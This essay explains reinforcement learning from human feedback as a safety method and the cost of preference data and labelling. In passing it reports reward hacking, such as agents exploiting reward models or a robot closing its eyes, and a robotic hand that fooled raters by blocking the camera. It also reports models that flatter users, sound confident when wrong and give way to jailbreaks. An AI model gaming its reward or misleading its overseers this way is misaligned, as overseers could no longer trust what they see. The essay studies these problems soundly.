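# Learning from human preferences as an AI safety method: the cost and limits of preference data

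## Learning from human preferences and the case for it as a safety method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system to produce outputs that people prefer. People compare pairs of outputs and mark the better one in each. Developers train a second model on thousands of these judgments to predict people's preferences, then train the system to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. They use RLHF when they cannot write the goal down. For example, nobody has a formula for a tactful refusal or an honest summary, but most readers can tell a good one from a bad one when they see them side by side.

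Learning from human preferences draws on revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that an observer can learn what people want from what they choose. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind applied the idea to large neural networks in 2017. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes it as the central method for fine-tuning the strongest language models, and lists OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat among the systems trained with it. Several of the people who developed the method worked on AI safety and wanted a way to give machines the goals their designers intend.

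RLHF has an ongoing cost because every judgement takes a person's time. Judgements about dangerous or highly technical outputs tend to cost more because they need both raters who can spot the fault and prompts that elicit it.

### From a comparison to a trained model

A language model goes through two stages of training before RLHF. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers written by people. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method's statistics, give reasons for adding RLHF. Good example answers are slow and expensive to collect, and qualities such as safety, politeness and tone seldom have one correct answer to copy. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

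Developers give the model a prompt, sample two outputs and show both to a rater, a person paid to judge them. The rater picks one. The prompt, the two outputs and the choice make up one comparison, the unit in which developers buy human feedback.

The comparisons train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that gives a single number, the score. A score means nothing by itself. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired contests into ratings, links scores to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, the probability that a rater prefers A is

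P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Chess ratings follow the same logic, with the gap between two players' points predicting how often one beats the other.

Suppose a user asks whether bleach and ammonia are safe to mix. Output A warns that the mixture gives off toxic gas, and output B gives mixing instructions. The half-trained reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5. The gap of 1.5 gives a probability of 0.82 that the rater will choose A. Scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same probability, since the formula uses only the gap. Training then adjusts the reward model to reduce its cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picks A, the loss is 0.20. If the rater picks B, the loss is 1.70, and its gradient with respect to the gap is about four and a half times as large.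 The reward model therefore learns very little from a comparison whose result it can already predict, although the rater's time costs just as much.

In the last step the language model, now called the policy, writes outputs to fresh prompts and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts the policy in small steps towards outputs with higher scores. The danger is that the reward model is reliable only for text resembling what the raters saw. Without some restraint, as Casper and colleagues note, language models often learn to produce nonsense. Developers therefore maximise the score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

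average of [ r(output) ] − τ × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and τ sets how heavily this movement is penalized. Under the best policy for this objective, each output's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/τ), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

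Suppose the two outputs to the bleach question are the only ones possible, and the starting model gives the warning 10 per cent of the time. The best policy gives the warning 33 per cent of the time with τ at 1, 69 per cent at 0.5 and 98 per cent at 0.25. When the penalty is small, the scores almost entirely determine the model's output. This is useful if the scores are right, but if they are wrong it can lead to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls.

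Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues set out the derivation. The formula for the best policy ties scores to probabilities, so one can run it backwards and read off the score that a given policy implies: τ times the logarithm of the output's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both outputs in a comparison answer the same prompt, so that term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. With π for the policy, π₀ for the starting model and β in place of τ, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

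P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [ log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B)) ]))

DPO applies the same cross-entropy loss directly to the policy. Training raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the other. DPO is simpler to run because it needs no second model and no fresh outputs during training. It still needs comparisons, and according to Liu and colleagues, an explicit reward model can be the better choice when the main concern is getting the most out of a small number of them.

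### The 2017 experiment

The method was designed from the start to use little human time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) noted that a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and reward, may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is more than people can grade. They estimated that the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude. They wrote that a solution must handle tasks where people can only recognise the desired behaviour, learn from non-experts, scale to large problems and be "economical with user feedback".

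"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari video games. Each task had a built-in score, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure success. In the Atari games, they also blacked out the part of the screen that showed the score. Contractors read a description of one or two sentences, then watched pairs of clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long. They were told to select the clip in which better things happen, and used the arrow keys to answer left, right, a tie or "can't tell". They had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. They took 3 to 5 seconds per answer on average.

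The researchers trained the reward model and the agent at the same time, taking new clips from the agent's current behaviour. To avoid wasting questions, they trained three reward models, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and sent the contractors the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. This early form of active selection had mixed results, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. The researchers also assumed that a rater answers at random one time in ten, because people make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious.

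On the robotics tasks, 700 comparisons brought the agent close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score. Human answers ranged from half as useful as error-free answers computed from the true score to equally useful, depending on the task. Human answers did better on one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the instructions told raters to favour an upright robot. The Atari games used 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more uneven. The agent learned a good deal on most of the games, but it never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. In Enduro, a driving game, it beat ordinary reinforcement learning because raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car.

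The experiments on these tasks took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time, and people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. The researchers also taught behaviours for which no score existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, and one of the researchers supplied them all in under an hour.

Christiano and his colleagues reported that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of human labour, which would cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, or about 0.7 cents per comparison. The computing cost $25. They concluded that, with the two costs so close, reducing human feedback further was already reaching diminishing returns.

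The conclusion fits the task used to estimate the cost, because anyone who has played Pong for five minutes can judge two seconds of it. Judging a legal argument or a piece of security code takes more expertise. The evidence is also thin in places, because each result with human raters came from a single run and an author did the judging for two of the robotics tasks.

When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the beginning of training, the agent often found strange ways to score well on an outdated reward model. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. Comparisons become outdated as the policy changes, so a developer has to keep paying for new ones.

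### The safety case

Much of the argument for RLHF starts from the problems with hand-written goals. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrated these with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes, and if it is rewarded for cleaning up messes, it can make more of them. If the designer rewards bleach consumption because good cleaning uses up bleach, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. They call this reward hacking, where a solution satisfies the formula but defeats its purpose. They also cite a real case, in which a circuit that an evolutionary algorithm had designed to keep time turned out to be a radio picking up the regular signal of a nearby computer.

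A person watching the robot close its eyes would reject the behaviour at once, even if they had never thought to forbid it. Demonstrating the right behaviour also avoids the need for a formula, but it fails when no human can perform the task. Nobody can show a one-legged robot how to do a backflip, for example, but people comparing its attempts only need to recognise what they want.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned this into a research programme and stated its two assumptions: that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough from data, and that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They drew on complexity theory to support the second. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponential time with known algorithms, while checking a proposed trip is quick.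 If the second assumption holds, people can train a system to do things they could not do themselves. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that checking a bare yes-or-no answer may be as hard as working it out, though asking for an explanation along with the answer usually makes checking easier.

Learning the reward does not eliminate reward hacking, because the policy can also exploit errors in the reward model. Leike and colleagues reproduced an Atari result in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score according to the reward model rose while its score in the game collapsed. Leike and colleagues called this possibly the greatest weakness of the approach. Their main remedy was to keep collecting human feedback during training so that raters could penalize each new exploit as it appeared, which again requires more comparisons.

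Another argument for RLHF is what it makes possible later. Amodei and colleagues used the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of ensuring good behaviour when the true objective is too expensive to check often. In their example, an office cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but set aside a stray mobile phone. When in doubt, it could ask the staff whether they have lost anything, but it cannot ask about every object. The designer might want to train it on how happy the user would be after spending hours inspecting the result, but has to rely on whether the floor looks clean. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) extends the term to systems that surpass human expertise and lists the high cost of frequent human evaluation among the practical difficulties.

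Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling for tasks that people struggle to judge directly. People first train an assistant on a task they can judge, then use it to help them judge a harder one, and repeat. To train a system that writes fantasy novels, a rater would have to read whole novels. Assistants could instead summarise the plot, track the characters and check the prose, and each of those jobs is easier to evaluate than the book. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small errors by the assistants would grow into large ones as the process repeats. In other proposals, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, a model also learns from an overseer whose attention is scarce. Before 2017 many machine learning researchers thought even basic learning from human preferences was impractical, and its early advocates wanted a working example partly so that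 research on the harder versions could begin.

### Objections and replies

Raters reward what they approve of, which is not always true or beneficial. A survey by Casper and colleagues describes a robotic hand that researchers trained to grasp an object, using raters who saw only flat images. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, where the raters could not tell that it wasn't grasping it. A language model can similarly win approval by sounding confident when it is wrong. Comparisons also fail to record how strongly people prefer one option to another. In an example from the same survey, option A is always worth 1 to the evaluator. Option B is worth 10, but the evaluator recognises its value only 40 per cent of the time and otherwise sees 0. The evaluator's own estimates of B average 4, yet A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons.

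Defenders of RLHF accept that consequences are hard to evaluate. They reply that most proposals for dealing with this difficulty still train a model on expensive evaluations, and improve those evaluations by giving raters tools, assistants or more time. This reply is persuasive for errors that a better-equipped rater would catch, but much less so for errors that no available help would reveal. The case for using RLHF with very capable systems depends on how common the second kind of error is.

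Critics also argue that RLHF changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves its underlying tendencies alone. A model may stop doing things that look bad but still do harmful things that look fine, and its improved behaviour may give developers a false sense of security. Casper and colleagues point out that models trained with RLHF had still leaked private information, invented facts, flattered their users and given way to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. Defenders reply that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF. Researchers can also train a model on the judgements of weak raters and have stronger raters check the result, which produces realistic examples of a system misleading its overseers. Defenders add that without RLHF, developers would have masked the same symptoms with cruder fixes. These replies don't establish that RLHF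 changes a model's underlying tendencies, only that using it need not stop anyone from investigating them.

The sharpest dispute is over whether RLHF sped up the commercial race in AI. Critics within the safety community argue that RLHF turned language models into products, that it was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success set off a race between Google and Microsoft. They conclude that a safety technique shortened the time left to solve the larger safety problems. Defenders reply that training on good example dialogues would have worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT spread because it was easy to access, was conversational, and revealed progress the public had missed. They also expect that someone would have developed RLHF anyway, and that holding it back would only have made the eventual jump in visible ability more abrupt. Critics answer that few other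 laboratories had built such a system by then.

No experiment can replay those years, so the argument rests on guesses about what other people would have done. The commercial defence also weakens the safety case for RLHF itself. If imitating good dialogues would have made almost as useful a product, then RLHF's direct contribution to the good behaviour of those early models was probably modest too, and more of the safety case has to rest on the oversight methods that build on it.

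### Human preferences in post-training in late 2026

Developers now use two cheaper signals alongside human comparisons in post-training, which is everything they do to a model after pretraining. The first is an automatic check, in which a program runs the model's code or compares its answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one, and the result serves as the reward. The second is AI feedback, in which a model makes the comparisons, often by following written principles. Liu and colleagues regard automatic checks as a complement to RLHF because the checks work only on tasks with verifiable answers and do not capture helpfulness, safety or tone. They also observe that many systems using AI feedback keep some human supervision to maintain its quality.

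Google is the most explicit of the large laboratories about its use of human preferences. Its public summary of Gemini's training data (Google, 2026) lists instruction-tuning, reinforcement learning and human-preference data as parts of the post-training dataset. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists the same three. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, which describes a model built for long reasoning, lists human preference data and adds reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, an area where automatic checks are strong.

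OpenAI describes its training in other terms. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's reasoning models learn to think before answering through reinforcement learning, and work on the model's alignment ranged from choosing the mix of pretraining data to grading outputs during reinforcement learning. The company also trained the model against an automated attacker to make it more resistant to malicious instructions. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows a template for European Union law, lists synthetic data from the company's own models, user interactions with products such as ChatGPT, and data created by vendors and experienced professionals. It has no separate entry for preference data, though preference comparisons could fall under the user data or the vendors' work.

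Anthropic discloses the least about training. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the 2026 release of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists both models' training data and methods among the details the company did not disclose. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, another 2026 model, improved in "constitutional adherence", or how well it follows the company's written principles. This measure of behaviour does not show how many human comparisons were used in training, because a model could reach the same result with many or few.

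One leading laboratory therefore still names human preferences as part of its training, and these documents do not show how large a part they play at the others. None of the companies reports how many comparisons it uses or its budget for them. Human judgement is most likely to be used where automatic checks are not available, which includes much of what people mean by safe behaviour.

### Three bottlenecks

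The price of annotation, the expertise of raters and the difficulty of writing adversarial prompts all limit RLHF as a safety method, but in different ways. Casper and colleagues divide RLHF's problems into tractable ones, which better practice within RLHF could reasonably solve, and fundamental ones, which would require a method that is no longer RLHF. They say the two categories are not sharply separated.

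They classify the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback as fundamental. With a fixed budget, a developer who pays raters to read long conversations can afford fewer comparisons. A developer who saves money by using free feedback from users risks collecting biased or even poisoned data. Better techniques can reduce this trade-off but not eliminate it.

Rater expertise raises both tractable and fundamental problems. Choosing suitable raters, instructing them well and catching careless mistakes are tractable. The survey treats it as a fundamental problem that people judge difficult tasks poorly even with full information and plenty of time. Paying for specialists makes it possible to evaluate harder tasks, but a more capable model can produce work that even specialists judge poorly.

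Adversarial prompts are inputs people write to draw out behaviour a developer wants to prevent. Casper and colleagues consider a model's vulnerability to such attacks tractable, and recommend adversarial examples as a way to improve the data. But raters can compare two responses to a dangerous request only after someone has thought of the request, and the prompts that still make a model fail become harder to find as it improves.

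## The scale and price of published preference datasets

Research papers are the best public record of what human preference data costs. Several include the number of comparisons collected, who made them and, less often, what the raters earned. The largest open datasets grew from roughly 65,000 comparisons in 2020 to 250,000 in 2026. The workforce changed more, from a few dozen contractors whom researchers supervised closely in early projects to thousands of paid raters, or anyone with a web browser, in recent ones.

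Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts and published the comparisons they used (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers compare a chatbot's replies (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022).

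Two newer datasets are larger. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, for which Meta paid people in five countries to choose the best of four outputs. The paper *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website where visitors ask two unnamed chatbots a question and vote for the better answer.

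| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters | Recruitment | Pay, where disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 (historical) | 64,832 | 21 answered a survey | Upwork, Scale, Lionbridge | Hourly wage, rate not given |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 (historical) | Rankings of 4 to 9 outputs for 33,207 prompts | About 40 | Upwork and Scale AI, with a screening test | Rate not given; 17 of 19 surveyed raters called it fair |
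| Bai and colleagues, 2022 (historical) | About 162,000 | 115 in the public release | Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork | "Significantly above" California's minimum wage |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 233,319 choices among four outputs | 3,603 | A data-labelling platform | $28 to $90 an hour |
| Termignon and colleagues, 2026 | More than 250,000 votes | Anonymous visitors | Public website | None |

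The rows count slightly different things. A rater who ranks 4 outputs produces 6 pairs, and one who ranks 9 produces 36, so InstructGPT's 33,207 prompts yielded roughly ten times as many pairs. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, so a reward model learns much less from 36 of them than from 36 separate comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs together as if they were separate judgements, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

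Datasets of volunteer votes get smaller when researchers clean them. The July 2026 release of the French data has 641,277 conversation turns and about 208,000 reactions. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of what influences the voters, kept 137,293 comparisons after dropping ties, turns without a vote and conversations in other languages. The French data's licence also forbids developers to train on answers from proprietary models and some open ones, so part of the set can't be used for RLHF.

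The three older sets no longer reflect how companies train models, but researchers still use them. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, trained models on both the Reddit summaries and Anthropic's conversations. Open developers who want newer human data can use NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest set. In his online book on RLHF (2026), Nathan Lambert calls the series the largest recent release of human preference data for training models. He says many teams new to RLHF use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model instead of human data. He adds that no open model yet comes with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it.

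### Anthropic's 2022 collection

Bai and colleagues had workers write prompts and compare replies in the same task. A worker typed a request into a chat window, and the model returned two replies. The worker picked the more helpful and honest one and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The interface also recorded how strong each preference was. The team discarded the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight.

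For the harmlessness data, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* reply. This let them keep pursuing a trick that worked, but it also made the conversations steadily worse. Bai and colleagues came to believe that this made it difficult to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advised other teams to have workers pick the better reply instead.

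The team began with US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who held the site's "master" qualification. Spot checks suggested that workers from the general and international pools produced considerably worse data. About 20 people produced about 80 per cent of the comparisons, so the researchers read their conversations and kept the workers whose writing was varied and sophisticated. They assessed writing rather than comparisons because it was much quicker, and they guessed that people who wrote well and asked interesting questions would also judge well. They also expected diverse data from many people's intuitions to give as good a return as a smaller, intensively checked set.

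The reward models were good enough to train a useful assistant, but when the researchers later labelled a sample themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63 per cent of the time. The researchers had not expected workers to check facts, and workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

If the 80 per cent share held throughout, the 20 busiest workers made about 6,500 comparisons each, and the reward model learned mainly from their preferences. Such concentration was common at the time. *WebGPT* (Nakano et al., 2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser, used 56 contractors, and the top five supplied about half the data.

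Anthropic's regular pool later settled at about 30 people. Roughly half came from Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task, and half from Upwork, where the team could pay by the hour. The Mechanical Turk workers produced 80 to 85 per cent of the pool's comparisons in a typical week. The researchers found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations with hourly pay than with pay by the task, which encouraged speed.

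The team collected the data in three stages. The first used a model trained to behave as if it had just read examples of good conversations, and produced 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. In the second, the model drafted several replies, most often 16, and a reward model trained on the earlier data picked the best ones to show to workers. This stage added 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons. In the third, workers talked to models trained with RLHF, which the team replaced about once a week for five weeks. This stage added 22,000 comparisons, all about helpfulness.

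The weekly replacement addressed a weakness in the reward model, which was less accurate when both replies were good. The early data contained few such pairs because the early model seldom wrote two good replies. Better models gave workers better replies to compare. Workers preferred the models trained with the fresh data, and the team ran another experiment with the dataset size held fixed to rule out the amount of data as the explanation. Bai and colleagues caution that the workers probably improved during the project, which may account for some of the gain.

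### The parts of the cost

A developer pays for more than the rater's choice. Somebody has to write the prompt, a model has to generate the outputs, and the rater has to read them. The developer also has to check the labels, manage the workforce, and start again when the model or the rules change.

OpenAI got most of InstructGPT's prompts free. Customers typed 26,584 of the 33,207 reward-model prompts into a public test page, and contractors wrote the rest. But customers rarely ask the questions that matter most for safety, and only about 7 per cent of those prompts contained sensitive content. A team that needs more sensitive prompts can pay people to write them, as Anthropic did.

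Generating text is cheap by comparison. Banerjee and colleagues spent $15.56 generating more than 100,000 conversations with a small open model, including the candidate replies and the simulated user's messages. Larger models cost more, and slow ones also take up raters' time. Anthropic's workers pointed out that the models drafting many replies took longer to respond, and the team raised the pay for those tasks.

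The time each comparison takes varies more than anything else. Stiennon and colleagues report that their training set took "thousands of labeler hours". Even 2,000 hours would be nearly two minutes for each of the 64,832 comparisons, while the video clips of 2017 took a few seconds each. The summaries took longer partly because raters had to write down what they understood from each one before seeing the original post, so that they could notice ambiguities the post would have cleared up.

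Newer kinds of output take even longer to compare. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) presents 6,858 comparisons of websites built by AI agents, and includes only those where the user spent between one and ten minutes trying the sites. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), raters compared long research reports. The guidelines suggest 10 to 15 minutes per pair and require at least three raters for each, so one final label takes 30 to 45 minutes of paid work. The researchers flagged any judgement that took less than three minutes.

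Checking raters' work takes labour that could have produced more data. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10 to 20 per cent of each rater's questions from a shared pool to compare raters' answers. They also paid raters for training before the real work began. Nakano and colleagues put applicants through a paid trial of a few hours, and did about 100 comparisons themselves as a standard for everyone else.

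The cost of management is harder to estimate because researchers do much of the work themselves. Stiennon and colleagues built their own labelling website, ran a chat room, held office hours and discussed disagreements with raters on video calls. Buying from a vendor replaces some of this work with contracts and long written instructions. Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000, with data arriving in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer can expect to discard more of the early batches, while the two sides are still agreeing on what the data should look like. Some buyers have had to threaten legal or financial action to get the data they ordered.

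The last part is repeat collection, since comparisons go out of date as the policy (the model being trained) changes. Each family of models also has its own writing style, so developers want "on-policy" comparisons, which use outputs from the policy or a close relative. Lambert notes that Meta collected data for Llama 2, its 2023 open model, in 14 stages. If a team isn't ready to use its comparisons when they arrive, they may be out of date by the time it is.

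A change in the instructions can also make old judgements useless. While collecting InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it reversed the order. A comparison made under the first instructions does not show which output the same person would have chosen under the second. The developer can reuse the prompt and the outputs but has to pay for a new judgement.

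### Price per comparison

The labour cost of one judgement is the hourly wage multiplied by the time it takes. At $20 an hour, a 4-second judgement costs about 2 cents and a 5-minute one about $1.67. Zhang and colleagues paid expert raters between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on education and country. At $90 an hour, a half-hour judgement costs $45. Zhang and colleagues were not hiring safety specialists, so these rates are only a rough guide to what specialists would charge.

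At those prices, 100,000 comparisons would cost about $2,200, $167,000 or $4.5 million. Most of the difference comes from how long each comparison takes. The expert earns four and a half times as much per hour as the other raters, but takes 450 times as long as the person making a 4-second choice.

Published estimates fall between the cheap and expensive ends of this range. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee et al., 2023) puts the price at $0.67 per comparison, which would pay for two minutes of work at $20 an hour. Banerjee and colleagues estimate $1.30 to $1.55 per sample, based on an Anthropic red-teaming project that spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers, who tried to make models behave badly. The higher figure comes from dividing that sum by the about 39,000 samples reported in the project's paper, and the lower one from dividing it by the roughly 45,000 in the public release.

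The second estimate is about twice as high as the first because it covers a whole red-teaming conversation rather than a single comparison. If each conversation includes about four comparisons, as in Anthropic's other data, the price is 33 to 39 cents per comparison, roughly half of Lee and colleagues' figure. That price also covers writing the prompts.

Banerjee and colleagues nevertheless price every human preference pair in their budget-matched experiment at $1.30 and test no alternative below $1.00, so they may overstate the price of human comparisons. But the $60,000 was a minimum that covered only the crowdworkers' labour, and researchers' time, software and discarded data would all raise the true figure. Banerjee and colleagues present $1.30 as what it might cost to commission similar data now, and do not claim that their other human datasets cost that much to make.

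### Why more money does not remove the trade-off

A developer with $500,000 to spend on labour could buy about 300,000 five-minute judgements at $20 an hour, or about 11,000 half-hour judgements at $90 an hour. With a larger budget, it would still have to choose between more comparisons and better ones.

Stiennon and colleagues had to choose between collecting several votes on each pair of summaries and comparing more pairs. A single rater agreed with the researchers 72 per cent of the time. On a sample where several people had judged the same pair, the majority vote of three agreed 77 per cent of the time. Using three votes throughout would have tripled the labour or cut the dataset to a third of its size, so they usually collected one vote per comparison. Their other results suggest that this was sensible, since doubling the data improved the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage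 points, while removing doubtful labels generally made the model worse.

That result comes from short summaries, where many of the errors were probably random and tended to cancel out, unlike errors that raters share. If most people prefer a reply with an impressive but broken link, three votes will confirm the mistake, and training on 100,000 more comparisons will reinforce it. Having raters open the link would fix this but takes longer. Safety faults that are hard to notice cause the same kind of shared error, so developers have more reason to pay for careful judgements of them than of summaries.

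Using unpaid volunteers avoids the cost of wages but gives the developer little control over the data. On the French website, about a third of the prompts are about science and education, partly because schools and universities use the site. Visitors do not need an account, so researchers know little about who is voting. A developer who needs comparisons on a particular danger cannot count on volunteers to ask about it.

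Some improvements in quality cost very little. Zhang and colleagues found that four ordinary samples from a model included a reply reflecting traditional values only 15 per cent of the time, averaged across 21 models. Raters who wanted such a reply usually could not express that preference, however many comparisons they made. Asking a model for four replies with diverse values raised the figure to 60 per cent. The same reasoning applies to safety, because raters cannot penalise a fault that both outputs share. But varied outputs help only if raters can recognise the better one.

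Skilled raters can also be hard to hire quickly at any price. Lambert reports that vendors have a limited supply of people and favour large or well-known customers. Developers have to book work in mathematics and coding weeks ahead, and often cannot postpone it if their model is late. They may then have to keep collecting comparisons of outputs from a model they no longer trust. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of preference data probably never reaches a final model.

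## Pay and spending in the data-labelling industry

Large AI laboratories buy much of their human data from vendors, companies that recruit workers, hand out tasks and sell the results. Among the best known are Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, all American. Vendors and laboratories rarely publish prices, partly because an order for data can reveal what a laboratory is working on. Hovde (*Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, 2025) notes that vendors work closely enough with developers to learn which abilities the developers are trying to improve. According to the magazine Sixth Tone, Chinese internet companies worry about the same kind of leak and send sensitive labelling to inland provinces instead of abroad. Outsiders therefore rely on journalists' unnamed sources, leaked accounts, lawsuits and workers for information about pay and spending.

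### What laboratories spend

Hovde, citing a June 2025 TIME article, put each leading laboratory's spending on data annotation at roughly $1 billion a year. *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, December 2025) reported rough estimates from investors and industry insiders of more than $10 billion a year for all training data, most of it from about five companies. That would average close to $2 billion a year for each of those companies.

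Vendors' revenues provide a partial check on the insiders' estimate of $10 billion for 2025. The two main suppliers, Surge and Scale, reportedly took in more than $1 billion and $870 million in 2024, together about a fifth of that estimate. The market was growing quickly, and Scale reportedly expected $2 billion in 2025. Even so, much of the $10 billion would have to go to smaller vendors or to people the laboratories hire directly, and the estimate may be too high.

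People in the industry also have reasons to distort the figures. A vendor looking for investors gains if the market seems large, while laboratories may prefer it to seem small. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist whom Dzieza and Field interviewed, suggested that laboratories talk less about data than about data centres because continually buying data undercuts their promise of AI that can learn new tasks without it.

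The best-known figure for China has even weaker support. Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, the Bosnian version of the story, attributes the figure to industry sources. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) says two entrepreneurs told Forbes that they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, which found at least nine American vendors selling to Chinese laboratories, gives roughly the same total but may be relying on the same estimate.

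If the $500 million figure is right, the six laboratories average about $83 million each, a twelfth of what Hovde reports for a leading laboratory. The real gap is probably smaller, because the figure excludes their spending on labelling within China. The figure also includes some ready-made datasets, which a vendor can sell to several buyers. American vendors evidently expect the business to grow. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor intends to open an Asian office in 2027, partly to win Chinese clients.

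Anthropic has disclosed more about its finances than most laboratories because it filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) before a planned sale of shares. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down the company's costs but does not list a separate amount for human data. It puts the cost of computing at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, including at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use.

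If Anthropic spent $1 billion a year on human data, in line with the 2025 estimate for a leading laboratory, that would be equal to about 8 per cent of its computing bill for training, research and internal use. By contrast, human labour cost more than computing in the 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues. The price of annotation therefore probably does not stop the richest laboratories from collecting more comparisons, though it still matters a great deal to universities and small developers.

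### What the money buys

These totals cover more than preference data. Vendors sell comparisons alongside several other products, and the newer products take far more labour.

*Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, by circe, describes how a friend produced worked solutions for Outlier, a Scale subsidiary. The friend set a mathematics problem with a single final answer, and the model tried to solve it step by step. He marked the first wrong line, wrote the correct step and let the model continue. A problem typically took up to three or four corrections.

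Rubrics are lists of criteria for marking a model's work. Dzieza and Field give an example from a medical benchmark released by OpenAI. When a user asks about an unresponsive neighbour, the model earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and start CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria. People who write rubrics said it was not unusual to spend ten hours or more on one. Laboratories order tens to hundreds of thousands of them for a single training run, according to people in the data industry.

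Vendors also build simulated environments where models can practise tasks, such as a copy of PowerPoint in which a model makes slides that are scored against a rubric. For programming, according to ChinaTalk, vendors buy companies' code along with the record of its bugs and how engineers fixed them. A developer can then give the model the broken version to repair. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) describes environments for banking websites that have to cover almost every step a user might take.

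Mercor says its contractors earn an average of $95 an hour, according to *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor*. At that rate, 100,000 rubrics taking ten hours each would cost $95 million in pay alone. The same number of half-hour expert comparisons would cost about $4.5 million at the rates in the previous section.

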